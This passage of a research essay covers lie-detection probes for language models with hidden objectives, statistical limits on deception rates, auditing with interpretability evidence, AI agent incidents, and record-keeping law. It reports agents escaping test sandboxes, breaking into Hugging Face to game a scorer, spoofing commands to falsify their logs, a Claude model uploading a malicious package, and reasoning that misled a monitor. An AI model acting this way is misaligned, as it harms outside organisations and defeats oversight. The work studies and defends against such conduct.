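In most of these tests, a prompt induces the lies. A hidden objective would come from training, so Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models to hide something. One kind assumed that the user was a woman and denied knowing the user's gender. They scored detectors by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed. A detector that guesses at random scores 0.5.

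| Detector | Models prompted to lie | Models trained to lie |
|---|---|---|
| The 2025 probe | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Classifier based on answers to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Probe on the model's answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |

The 2025 probe's AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so part of its failure came from a threshold that no longer fit the scores. The type of lie also mattered. When the researchers put the secret about gender in a prompt instead of training it into the model, this probe still performed at chance.

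Four months later, *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) reported highly effective probes in the same setting. These probes were trained on about 153,000 transcripts and read six layers instead of one. In one test, two models gave the same denial of having a certain hidden goal, but one of them did have it. With the written reasoning removed, a probe caught 94% of the lies with 3% false alarms. In a similar test with other goals, the AUROC reached 99.7%.

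The activations of such models therefore seem to contain the relevant information, but the 2025 probe did not detect it. Anyone who had taken its clean readings as evidence of honesty would have been wrong. The same could happen with the newer probes, whose training data is largely artificial, as Hollinsworth and colleagues acknowledge. Other results on identical wording are also mixed. Al Zami and colleagues built a direction from questions the model could answer and questions nobody could answer. It separated false from true uses of "I do not know the answer" on two models and narrowly on a third, but failed on the fourth.

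### Why invented lies are a weak test

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, meaning a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. They point to three ways in which an apparent example can be something else:

- **A reflex.** A model trained to answer wrongly whenever the user is called Alice may not be trying to make Alice believe anything.
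- **Roleplay.** In one benchmark, the model plays a secret service agent whom the President asks about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro denied the breach, but added descriptions of its posture and facial expression, as if it were writing fiction.
- **A changed belief.** When a system prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different model, it kept to this under most questioning. It may have believed it, in which case it was not lying.

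A probe could catch 95% of the lies in a test set and still miss a model pursuing its own goal, or it could miss most of the test lies and catch that model. Better labelling only partly solves this. To label a statement as a lie, researchers must first show that the model believes otherwise, which Cooney and colleagues point out is itself a form of lie detection. Test sets therefore tend to leave out the lies that are hardest to detect.

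Instances of deception might also share no internal signal for a probe to detect. Smith and colleagues compare this to a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another. The program may find each one by searching through moves, without any internal feature that stands for "discovered attack". They doubt that language models work in exactly this way, but deception could similarly be a pattern in behaviour with no single internal cause.

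### An upper limit from finding nothing

Veterinary authorities face a similar problem when declaring a country's cattle free of a disease. Absolute proof would require a perfect test on every animal, as Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024) point out in a review of ways to show that a population is free from infection. Authorities instead choose a low infection rate, called the design prevalence, and ask how likely a clean survey would be if the disease were at least that common.

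*Substantiating freedom from parasitic infection* gives the probability that one randomly chosen individual tests positive:

$$p\,s + (1-p)(1-c)$$

Here p is the true rate, s is the test's sensitivity, and c is its specificity, the share of healthy individuals that test negative. If people investigate every positive and correctly dismiss the false ones, the second term disappears. *Sub-national modelling of surveillance sensitivity to inform declaration of disease elimination* makes this assumption for wild polio in Nigeria. The probability of n tests without a confirmed positive is then (1 − ps)ⁿ, as with random checks of a company's records. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper limit:

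$$p_{\max} = \frac{1 - 0.05^{1/n}}{s} \approx \frac{3}{n\,s}$$

If the company screens 3,000 randomly chosen conversations with a probe whose sensitivity is 95%, and reviewers confirm none of its alarms, the upper limit on the rate of deception is 3 / (3,000 × 0.95), or about 0.1%. If more than about one conversation in 950 were deceptive, there would have been less than a 5% chance of getting no confirmed alarms. At a million conversations a month, a rate at that limit would mean about 1,050 deceptive ones.

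The same clean result gives a different limit if the sensitivity is lower:

| Sensitivity | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|
| 95%, as in the example | 0.11% |
| 73.2%, the 2025 probe after Cooney and colleagues' correction | 0.14% |
| 47%, the best detector in Al Zami and colleagues' tests at 1% false positives | 0.21% |
| 18.9%, the *AgentDecept* probe at 1% false positives | 0.53% |
| 0% | None |

The company can therefore make up for a mediocre probe by screening more conversations. But if the probe cannot detect the kind of deception in question, screening more will not help, and the clean result will not reveal this limitation.

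The limit depends on several assumptions:

- The sensitivity measured on known examples also applies to the unknown ones. This is the assumption most likely to fail. An average of 95% could mean that the probe catches 19 equally common kinds of deception every time and a twentieth kind never, in which case the limit does not apply to the twentieth.
- The model did not make its lies easier to detect while researchers were measuring the sensitivity. Cooney and colleagues list this as an open problem, along with testing detectors against models trained to evade them.
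- The sample is random, and its conversations are independent. Infected cattle cluster in herds, and deceptive conversations might cluster among a few customers or tasks.
- The conversations cover the conditions that matter. By the same formula, Claude Sonnet 4.5's clean result on Anthropic's 100 scenarios would put its rate of misbehaviour below 3%, but steering it away from suspicion of a test raised the rate to as much as 8–9%.
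- Reviewers recognise a true alarm. At a false positive rate of 1%, they would have about 30 false alarms to dismiss, and if they also dismissed one true alarm in five, the limit would rise to 0.13%.
- The company decided beforehand what counts as deception, and which model version and period the claim covers.

Even if all of these hold, the limit applies to how often the model deceives, not to whether it has a hidden objective. A model might act on such an objective once in a million conversations. To bring the limit down to that rate, the company would have to screen about 3.2 million conversations and review about 32,000 false alarms.

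### Finding is easier than ruling out

Neel Nanda argues in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* that interpretability may be able to show that a model is misaligned, but that failing to do so "tells us little". Current tools miss things, and models seem to contain a long tail of messy special-purpose rules alongside their cleaner structure. Nanda asks whether one would have to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of a model before ruling out deception.

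The arithmetic supports this for a weak probe. If a probe flags 19% of deceptive responses and 1% of honest ones, an alarm makes the odds of deception 19 times higher. A clean reading lowers them by only 18%, because 81% of deceptive responses and 99% of honest ones also read clean. If the probe caught 95% of deceptive responses, a clean reading would cut the odds to about a twentieth. Nanda's phrase is therefore too strong for behaviour that closely resembles the test cases, but it seems right for a hidden objective, because nobody knows how often a probe would catch one. That rate matters less after an alarm, because investigators can look for other evidence, as Anthropic's researchers did when they found the faulty data behind Opus 4.6's language switching.

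One commenter on Nanda's post suggested that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out whatever might be hiding in the rest. Another replied that no explanation so far accounts for more than about 20–50% of even the tiny parts of a model it addresses. Nanda added that parts that make sense individually might still combine in unexpected ways. Another commenter would settle for knowing whether deception is high and rising or low and falling. That is easier to answer, but a change in the probe's sensitivity could also produce a trend in the readings.

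### Several instruments

Nanda proposes combining many imperfect safeguards instead. As in a cascade, an instrument that is no more accurate than the others still helps if it makes different errors. If three instruments each miss 20% of deceptive conversations, and their misses are independent, only 0.8% (0.2³) of those conversations get past all three.

Now suppose that none of the instruments can detect a particular tenth of the deceptive conversations, and that this tenth accounts for half of each instrument's misses. Each instrument still misses 20%, but all three together miss 10.1%. Adding twenty more instruments that also miss that tenth would not bring the figure below 10%.

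Shared training data can create such a blind spot. Natarajan and colleagues wrote instructions for 16 types of deception and trained a probe on each. The scores of six probes, including those for evasion, forgery and white lies, had an average correlation of about 0.85. These six probably make many of the same mistakes, although some correlation is desirable because perfect detectors would always agree.

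Two very different instruments can fail together if they share an assumption. In Cooney and colleagues' tests, the 2025 probe reads activations, while the classifier based on unrelated questions uses only the probabilities the model gives to "yes" and "no". Both had learned from examples in which the model was instructed to lie, and both fell to about chance on the trained models. An auditor would not have learned from either result that the other instrument had failed.

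A language model judge that read the transcripts, including the written reasoning, did much better on the trained models, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. That score is partly an artefact, because the researchers had kept only responses whose reasoning revealed the secret. On prompted lies by Llama 3.3 70B, the same judge scored 0.53 and the 2025 probe scored 0.84. The judge and the probe fail on different cases, so a clean result from both is stronger evidence than a clean result from either alone.

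An auditor can check whether two instruments tend to miss the same lies by running both on one set of labelled lies and counting those that both miss. If one misses 20% and the other 10%, both would miss 2% if their misses were independent. If the actual figure is 9%, the second instrument catches only about half of what the first missed, instead of nine-tenths. Because this test uses known lies, it cannot show whether both instruments miss a kind of deception that nobody has yet put in a test set.

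## How well does internal evidence hold up in audits and incident investigations?

Suppose the company gives an auditor everything it has on the customer's patch, including probe scores, feature labels, lens readouts and steering test results. The auditor, a person or a language model, must use this material to write a report that someone else can check. Even accurate readings are of little use if the auditor cites them for claims they do not support.

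### Reports that cite the wrong evidence

*White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (Yoo, 2026) tested how internal evidence changes the reports an AI auditor writes. The auditor, a small open language model called Qwen 2.5 7B, read 60 passages from AI laws and policies. For each passage, it had to identify the issues, quote the text behind each finding, cite any relevant evidence and state its uncertainty. The internal evidence came from another small model, Gemma 2 2B, as it read the same passage.

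The auditor always received the passage and the same instructions. Yoo varied the rest across ten conditions, which gave 600 reports:

- No further evidence.
- Surface evidence, meaning up to five sentences from the passage that contained the most words such as "obligation" or "risk".
- One kind of internal evidence at a time, in five versions: sparse autoencoder features, the same kind of features with raw machine-written labels, logit lens readouts, steering results, and short descriptions based on the features.
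- Internal evidence of four kinds combined.
- A hybrid of the surface evidence and the combined internal evidence.
- Shuffled evidence, which was the combined internal evidence for a different passage. The auditor did not know about the swap.

Human reviewers wrote a model answer for each passage before they saw any reports. They then scored all 60 reports from each of four conditions for grounding and misuse, on a scale of 1 to 5. Grounding is how well a report ties its main claims to the passage. Misuse is how far it relies on irrelevant internal evidence or reads too much into it, so a lower score is better.

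| Evidence | Correctness | Grounding | Usefulness | Misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface | 4.68 | 4.52 | 4.68 | 1.00 |
| Internal, combined | 4.60 | 3.25 | 4.00 | 2.50 |
| Hybrid | 4.70 | 4.50 | 4.92 | 2.13 |
| Shuffled | 3.63 | 2.67 | 2.63 | 5.00 |

The auditor made 10.13 citations per report with internal evidence and 3.87 with surface evidence, but grounding was worse with internal evidence in 53 of the 60 cases. The auditor still made 9.65 citations per report when the evidence belonged to another passage, so the number of citations doesn't indicate the quality of a report.

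Of the 60 reports with shuffled evidence, 39 scored at least 4 for both correctness and misuse. The auditor could still read the passage, so it often reached a sound conclusion and then supported it with irrelevant readings. Only three of the 39 warned that the evidence was weak. A reader who checked only the conclusions would have approved most of the other 36.

The misuse scores partly follow from the design, because surface evidence contains no internal readings to misuse and every internal reading in the shuffled condition is irrelevant. The missing warnings and the drop in correctness are more informative. Correctness was lower with shuffled evidence than with surface evidence in 54 of 60 cases, so irrelevant readings seem to have made the conclusions worse as well as the citations.

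The hybrid reports were the most useful on average. They scored higher on usefulness than reports based on surface evidence alone in 17 cases, the same in 40 and lower in three. One passage, from China's rules on algorithmic recommendations, covered both confidentiality and complaints. The auditor found the confidentiality issue with internal evidence alone, but tied its report less closely to the text. It covered both issues when given the hybrid package.

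Yoo suggests that the quoted sentences keep the auditor's attention on the passage. But the hybrid package averaged about 23 pieces of evidence and the surface package about three, so the gain may come from having more material. Yoo did not test surface evidence with shuffled internal evidence. If that combination had scored just as well, the content of the internal evidence could not explain the gain. Misuse was also higher with the hybrid package than with surface evidence in all 60 cases.

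The auditor cited evidence with readable labels far more often than other evidence. From the combined package, it cited 93% of the sparse autoencoder entries, 34% of the logit lens entries and about 3% of the steering results. Each package had only about one sparse autoencoder entry, which may partly explain the high rate. But the rate was 96% when the entries came from the wrong passage, so relevance made little difference.

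Yoo also used patching to look for a causal signal in Gemma. On short questions about whether a text imposes a duty, average recovery was 0.20 at layer 7 and 0.14 at layer 8, both above the experiment's threshold of 0.09. No layer passed the threshold on questions about which authority is responsible. When the prompt was reworded, no layer passed on the duty questions either. This support is much narrower than labels such as "transparency" and "accountability" suggest.

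Both models are small, and a stronger auditor might notice that its evidence is irrelevant. Internal evidence also had little chance to help in this task, because the passage settles what the law requires, regardless of Gemma's activations. In an audit of a model's own behaviour, the internals may be the main subject. The experiment therefore gives much stronger evidence that an auditor can misuse internal readings than that the readings lack value. Yoo did not test human auditors. Yoo also did not measure the accuracy of the interpretability tools, so some of the poor results may come from noisy tools.

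Before relying on an automated auditor, the company could run the same control by secretly replacing the readings for the customer's patch with those from another request and checking whether the auditor flags a problem.

### A shared set of features

Yoo's auditor also had no way to tell whether a feature was unusual. A feature labelled "transparency" might be active on most policy texts in most models. To provide a baseline, Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, propose building one set of features from several models and using it to examine each new one:

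1. Researchers run a panel of models on the same text and record the activations at one layer of each.
2. They train an encoder that turns all these activations into a single list of feature strengths, z. Each panel model i has its own decoder, Dᵢ, which rebuilds its activation from z.
3. They label the features once and freeze them.
4. To audit a new model, called the target, they run it and the panel on the same text. They train only a new decoder, D⋆, to rebuild the target's activation h⋆ from z.
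5. They train a separate sparse autoencoder on the remainder, r, which is whatever the new decoder cannot rebuild.

$$\hat{h}_i = D_i\,z, \qquad \hat{h}_\star = D_\star\,z, \qquad r = h_\star - D_\star\,z$$

Each feature keeps its number and label from one audit to the next. Each model's decoder has one direction per feature, and its length indicates how much the feature contributes to that model's activations. An auditor can see, for example, that feature 512 has a long direction in the new model and short ones in every panel model. With a separate sparse autoencoder for each model, feature 512 in one is unrelated to feature 512 in another.

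Suppose a feature labelled "code written only to satisfy tests" is active on the customer's bug report. In an atlas, this is a fact about the panel, because z comes from the panel's activations and not from the target's. Wu and Che count the feature as evidence about the target only if at least one other condition holds:

- The target's decoder also gives the feature substantial weight.
- The feature matches the difference in behaviour that the auditor is investigating.
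- Changing the feature changes the target's output.

A decoder describes how a model uses a feature across a whole body of text, so a large weight does not show that the model used the feature on this bug report.

Wu and Che tried the method on five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They built one atlas without Mistral and another without Qwen, then used each to audit the missing model. To test the remainder, they trained three hidden objectives into each audited model, such as promoting a fictional dessert brand. In all six cases, intervening on the remainder's features stopped the planted behaviour. On Mistral, the atlas method ranked the planted objective first, while neither an ordinary sparse autoencoder nor a method that compares two models at a time did so.

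These objectives were narrow and the researchers knew what they had planted, so the test provides little evidence about broad objectives that arise by accident. The remainder also contains much more than hidden objectives. The atlas explained 41% of the variance in Mistral's activations and 27% in Qwen's, compared with 47% to 69% for the panel models. Part of Qwen's remainder was related to law-and-order framing of political questions, and steering along it changed Qwen's answers. Wu and Che treat this as a difference between Qwen and that particular panel, not as a fault in Qwen. With a different panel, the same feature might not stand out. The method also requires access to the target's activations.

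### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI tested tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that involve exploiting software flaws. Some agents escaped their isolated environment through Artifactory, the service that supplied them with software packages. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into production systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

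*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026) is based mainly on about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' unedited chains of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents exchanged. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and a researcher from the safety group Redwood Research conducted the investigation. They spent six days at OpenAI and could question its researchers.

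The investigators could not query the main model, an unreleased research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not use it either. OpenAI's technical report, which is consistent with this, says the company had locked down the weights of this family of models by 23 July and stopped all use of the main model on 25 July, four days before it agreed the terms of the investigation with METR. It moved the checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) to restricted storage, so the model still existed.

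Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, searched both reports for the words "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" and found none of them. OpenAI may have examined the model's internals without publishing the results, but neither report bases any finding on internal evidence.

The transcripts and messages still showed that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that turned out to be impossible, and they were looking for a way to fool the program that scored their work. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this program worked. Agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task and unethical. When a model writes this openly about its actions, internal readings add less evidence about whether it knew they were wrong.

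To check how complete the transcripts were, METR chose 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. It concluded that the agents in its dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. But many transcripts had gaps, and METR estimates that they covered slightly more than 90% of that activity.

Some of the records were also false. Agents expected the scoring program to read their transcripts, so they developed a way to appear to run one command while running another. METR found clear evidence of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. In one, the command should have printed "REAL" but returned "SPOOFTEST". All the cases METR found were small tests, but it cannot rule out better-hidden ones. An agent that can interfere with the software around it can falsify parts of its own log.

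The investigators also had far too much text to read themselves, so they relied heavily on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved in the attack. These agents missed data, reported differences that did not exist and tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. METR did not catch Sol lying, but says it might not have noticed if Sol had. METR could trace many messages to their authors, so its account of the overall sequence of events is better supported than individual anecdotes that nobody checked in full.

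### What Anthropic could test

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had reached the internet during tests and gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. Anthropic said at the time that the models appeared to have attacked real systems because they believed the systems were part of a simulation. In September, Anthropic revised this account, saying it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on Claude's own statements about them.

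Unlike METR, Anthropic could run the models again, and it used four methods:

| Method | What it could establish | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the transcripts | What the model did and what reasons it wrote | Whether those were its real reasons |
| Asking follow-up questions | Whether the model's account stayed consistent | Which of its answers, if any, was accurate |
| Rerunning the model from edited transcripts | Which changes to the text changed its behaviour | How the model represented the situation internally |
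| Reading activations | Whether the readings differed from what the model wrote | Whether the readings showed what the model believed |

The most serious incident involved Claude Mythos 5, whose task was to find a secret in a fictional company's systems. Its instructions said it had no internet access, but it did because of a configuration error. The model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public source of Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model wrote throughout that it was in a simulation.

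Anthropic showed each result the model had received to a fresh copy of Mythos 5, without the surrounding context. The copies judged 79% of the results to be from real systems, but during the incident the model clearly identified such evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions. It could evidently recognise signs of the real internet but rarely did so while working on the task.

Next, Anthropic reran the model from just before it committed to uploading the package. When Anthropic added evidence that the internet was real, the share of runs in which the model said the internet might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. But the model still took actions outside its test environment in about 45% of runs, the same as without the added evidence. It abandoned the original upload route only when it was told outright in a message that the target was on the public internet. This is good evidence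 that the model's behaviour did not depend much on its stated belief that it was in a simulation.

The evidence from activations is weaker. Anthropic used a tool called the T-lens, which measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a given word. In sentences describing the environment as simulated, words such as "probably" and "perhaps" scored highly at 11.6% of tokens, compared with 8.2% in a matched control. Anthropic also used natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in words. In 44 of the 234 actions where the model had called the environment simulated, these descriptions suggested that it was real. Anthropic considers these results inconclusive on their own and only weak support for the view that the model had unspoken doubts.

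This caution seems right, especially about the 44 actions, for which Anthropic reports no matched control. Fresh copies of Mythos 5 usually recognised the evidence as real. The autoencoder's verbalizer normally starts as such a copy, so it might have drawn that conclusion itself from web addresses and other details in the activation. In its reruns, Anthropic edited only text, not activations, so it also did not test whether any hidden doubt affected the model's actions.

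The tool also sometimes described the model as rationalising. It did so consistently for 103 of 2,430 answers in which Mythos 5 called its actions harmless and its environment simulated. Anthropic notes that a phrase such as "building a justification for continuing" may only describe what the model was writing. In another incident, an unreleased research model gave answers of this kind when it continued its task, but not when it agreed to stop. That comparison does not show whether the tool detected rationalising or only described the text, because a model that agrees to stop has no reason to write a justification for continuing.

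In the original run, the research model stopped attacking a system once it recognised the name of a real company. The transcript alone could not show how typical this was. When Anthropic reran the model from the point where it recognised the name, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of runs, so the original outcome may have been lucky. METR could not rerun the main model in OpenAI's incident, but the large number of agents gave it some idea of how typical their behaviour was. Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined.

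Anthropic's results also show that written reasoning can mislead an automated monitor. One monitor, a language model that reviews transcripts after the event, flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions during the incident. When Anthropic removed Mythos 5's reasoning and left only the messages, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50%. The first rate was apparently so low because the monitor accepted the claim in the reasoning that everything was simulated.

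Anthropic trusts written reasoning and follow-up answers most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. But its main correction relies heavily on reruns, which showed that the stated belief did not explain the behaviour well. The activation readings support the same conclusion but add little to the case.

Outsiders cannot yet check those readings. Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript, but not the model's weights. It has agreed to an independent investigation by METR, initially for eight weeks. In its announcement, Anthropic says METR will have wide-ranging access, including to transcripts and staff, but does not mention activations.

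### What to preserve after an incident

The most important thing to preserve is the model itself, in a form investigators can run. OpenAI had good reason to lock up a model that had just broken into another company's systems, but investigators can record a model's activations without letting it act, by running finished transcripts through it on an isolated computer with no tools or network connection. Follow-up questions and reruns are riskier because the model has to produce new text, but they don't require real tools either. In Anthropic's longer reruns, another Claude model simulated the tools' replies.

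Checkpoints from earlier in training can help find the cause. Anthropic compared the final version of Mythos 5 with another version trained from the same intermediate checkpoint, but with more training on respecting limits, such as accepting that a task was impossible. On a scale from 1 to 10, where higher scores mean more biased reasoning, the other version averaged about 2.8 and the final version about 4.1. This supports Anthropic's conclusion that leaving some of that training out of Mythos 5 was a mistake.

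Investigators also need a complete replay log. In long runs, software may replace earlier text with a summary to save space, so the log should include each summary and when the model received it. The log should also include accurate times for the model's actions. OpenAI's transcripts did not give the time of each action, so METR had to reconstruct the times, and it checked its method against exact times for 20 actions.

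Replaying the runs would also require much less storage than saving their activations. If METR's 1,300 transcripts averaged 5 million tokens, the tokens would take up about 26 gigabytes, while the residual stream for the 80-layer model used as an example earlier would take up about 8.5 petabytes.

A replay could be accurate even where the agents' false commands left the transcript wrong about which command the computer ran. The model's activations depend on the text it read and wrote, and METR found that the technique did not let agents see any output missing from the transcript. Missing text is a bigger problem. When an agent's environment reset, part of its recent transcript disappeared, and nobody can regenerate the activations without that text.

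Some records have to be stored where the agents cannot reach them. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator access to systems that would probably have let them edit the message board. OpenAI copied the board on 20 July. METR thinks major changes are unlikely but cannot rule them out. Regular copies to a separate system would have let it compare versions of the board and look for edits. Responders also need to copy compromised machines before wiping and rebuilding them.

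The company may need these records long after the event. Anthropic found a fourth incident in August 2026 while gathering transcripts for METR. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January, and Anthropic's first search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed it. If Anthropic had deleted its transcripts after six months, it would have lost the record of this incident before finding it.

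## What do laws require to be recorded, and who may see it?

In the example, the company alone decided what to record about the customer's patch and how long to keep it. Lawmakers have started to set minimum duties. The EU's AI Act and California's main law on frontier models require logs of events, documents about risk and reports of incidents, but neither expressly requires anyone to record activations. The EU has gone further on access, and its regulator can now demand to inspect a model's internals.

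| Rule | Who must comply | Applies from | What they must record or keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 12 | Providers of high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Automatic logs of events |
| AI Act, Articles 19 and 26 | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | Same dates | The logs they control, for at least six months |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Providers of high-risk systems | Same dates | No records, but overseers must be able to interpret the output |
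| AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | 2 August 2025 | Evaluations, adversarial tests and serious incidents |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | 1 January 2026 | Safety frameworks, risk summaries and incident reports |

### Event logs for high-risk systems

The AI Act's logging duties cover systems it classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses creditworthiness. A general coding assistant is not normally classed as high-risk, so these duties would probably not apply to the customer's patch.

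*Article 12* of the EU AI Act, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires high-risk systems to allow "the automatic recording of events". The logs must cover events that help people identify risks and major modifications, and monitor the system after its release and in everyday operation. The article lists specific contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. Those logs must show when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, which input led to a match and who verified the result. For other high-risk systems, aai-institute notes, the Act gives no specific guidance on what data to record. BAUER GROUP's draft compliance notes, *Record-Keeping*, treat the biometric items as a minimum for every high-risk system, which the article does not require.

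If a provider runs a probe on a high-risk system, an alarm from the probe could count as an event that helps identify a risk, and the provider might then have to log it. But Article 12 does not require the provider to run a probe or to keep the activations that triggered an alarm.

Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the system. Anthropic took longer than this six-month minimum to find its fourth incident.

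Article 14 requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to "correctly interpret" its output, taking into account the interpretation tools available. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) points out that the article sets no standard of accuracy and no method of checking. A provider could comply by giving overseers a heat map of the words a model attended to, even if the map showed little about how the model reached its answer.

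These duties were due to start in August 2026 for some high-risk systems and in August 2027 for others. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They now start on 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for those that are part of regulated products, such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by then have to comply only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

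### Looking inside general-purpose models

Article 55 of the EU AI Act, which is already in force, covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Providers must evaluate these models with state-of-the-art methods, document adversarial tests, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The article does not mention activations. If reading activations became part of the state of the art, a regulator could argue that providers must do it during evaluations, but they would still not have to store activations from ordinary traffic.

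Since 2 August 2026, Article 92 has allowed the European Commission, through its AI Office, to evaluate such models itself. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the Commission can do so when the information it demanded is insufficient or when the Act's scientific panel warns of a systemic risk. Providers that refuse access face fines.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, sets out what the Commission may demand access to, including source code, weights and the hosting infrastructure. It may also demand access "to inspect and modify the system state" while someone interacts with the model. Activations are part of that state, so the phrase appears to cover recording and changing them, as in patching and steering. The Commission can ask for any access the provider's own employees have,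 as long as it is appropriate to the purpose of the evaluation.

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators often have limited access, limited information and little time. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models calls for evaluators to have "appropriate" access but does not define the term.

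The Commission has the power to look, but the evidence may no longer exist. If the company has deleted its replay log, the Commission can run the model on new inputs but can't recover what happened when the model wrote the customer's patch. For systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, the Digital Omnibus partly addresses this by letting the AI Office order the provider to retain any data the Office considers necessary for checking compliance. That could presumably include replay logs, but only if the provider still has them.

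### California's SB 53

California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the copy in AGORA, an archive of AI legislation (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and, when they release a model, summarise their risk assessments, including how far outside evaluators took part. They must send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months.

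All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. None of these duties requires activations or logs of individual runs.

Internal evidence could still matter under two of the law's provisions. One type of reportable incident is a model using "deceptive techniques" against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this behavior, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A company might have to report such deception if its probe detected it, but might never discover it without a probe. The duty therefore gives companies a slight incentive not to look for deception.

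The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable ones made in good faith. If a company announced that its probes had shown its model to have no hidden objectives, while its researchers knew that the probes missed most trained-in deception, it might struggle to defend that statement as reasonable.

A 2025 New York State Senate bill would set stricter requirements for test records. While a model is deployed and for five years afterward, developers would have to keep enough detail about their tests for outsiders to replicate them. For a probe, that would presumably include the training examples and the threshold. These records would make the probe's published error rates much easier to check, but they would not include its readings from ordinary use.

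### The audit gap

Seth and Sankarapu argue that governments increasingly want assurance about properties, such as the absence of hidden objectives, that outsiders cannot verify from a model's behaviour. They call the difference between the access such assurance needs and the access verifiers have the "audit gap". Their position paper examines 21 laws, standards and voluntary frameworks. Seventeen are governance instruments from 13 jurisdictions, and the other four, including a vetoed California bill, are there for comparison. They coded each one as follows:

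1. They identified what it requires, what would have to be true of a model for that requirement to be meaningful, and what evidence it accepts.
2. They placed the access that this evidence assumes on a five-step scale: behaviour only, documents, partial internal access (including activations), full access to weights and training data, and access through the state.
3. They compared this with the access that four evaluators, AISI, METR, Apollo Research and FAR.AI, routinely had under voluntary agreements in 2024 and 2025.
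4. They marked the instrument green if that access was enough, amber if controlled access in a secure setting could close the gap, and red if closing it would take access that verifiers do not have at scale.

Three instruments are red: the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, SB 53, and the vetoed California bill SB 1047. Sixteen are amber. Singapore's testing framework is part green and part amber, and a United Nations resolution has no colour. The paper's text refers to four red rows, apparently because it counts SB 1047 twice.

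The colours depend heavily on judgement. The table lists behaviour and documents as the evidence that both SB 53 and Article 55 assume, but SB 53 is red and Article 55 is amber. Seth and Sankarapu justify the red by saying that SB 53 requires claims about the absence of hidden objectives, but no such claims appear in the law's text. The law requires developers to assess catastrophic risks and publish summaries, which they can do without proving that anything is absent. Seth and Sankarapu also describe SB 53 as having no civil penalties, although AGORA's summary lists them.

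Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge some of these limits. They checked only four of the 21 instruments against the primary legal texts, and they accept that many may be meant to make companies follow a careful process, not to establish facts about a model. They also tried other codings of five disputed rows, and 17 of the 21 instruments still had a gap for at least one kind of claim. But this test keeps their most disputable assumption, that the instruments call for absence claims.

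Their underlying point does not depend on the colours. A model with a hidden objective can produce the same test outputs as a model without one, so no study of those outputs can tell them apart. The coding also leaves out the Commission's new power to inspect a running model, because it relies on voluntary agreements from 2024 and 2025. That power narrows the gap in law, but it will take actual evaluations to show how much the gap narrows in practice.

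To close the gap, Seth and Sankarapu propose a voluntary pilot. A developer would make a specific claim, such as that its model reliably refuses to help make biological weapons, and support it with ordinary test results and three kinds of internal evidence:

- a linear probe that predicts whether a prompt should trigger the behaviour
- an intervention showing that removing certain components stops the behaviour
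- a comparison showing that the relevant structure appeared during safety training

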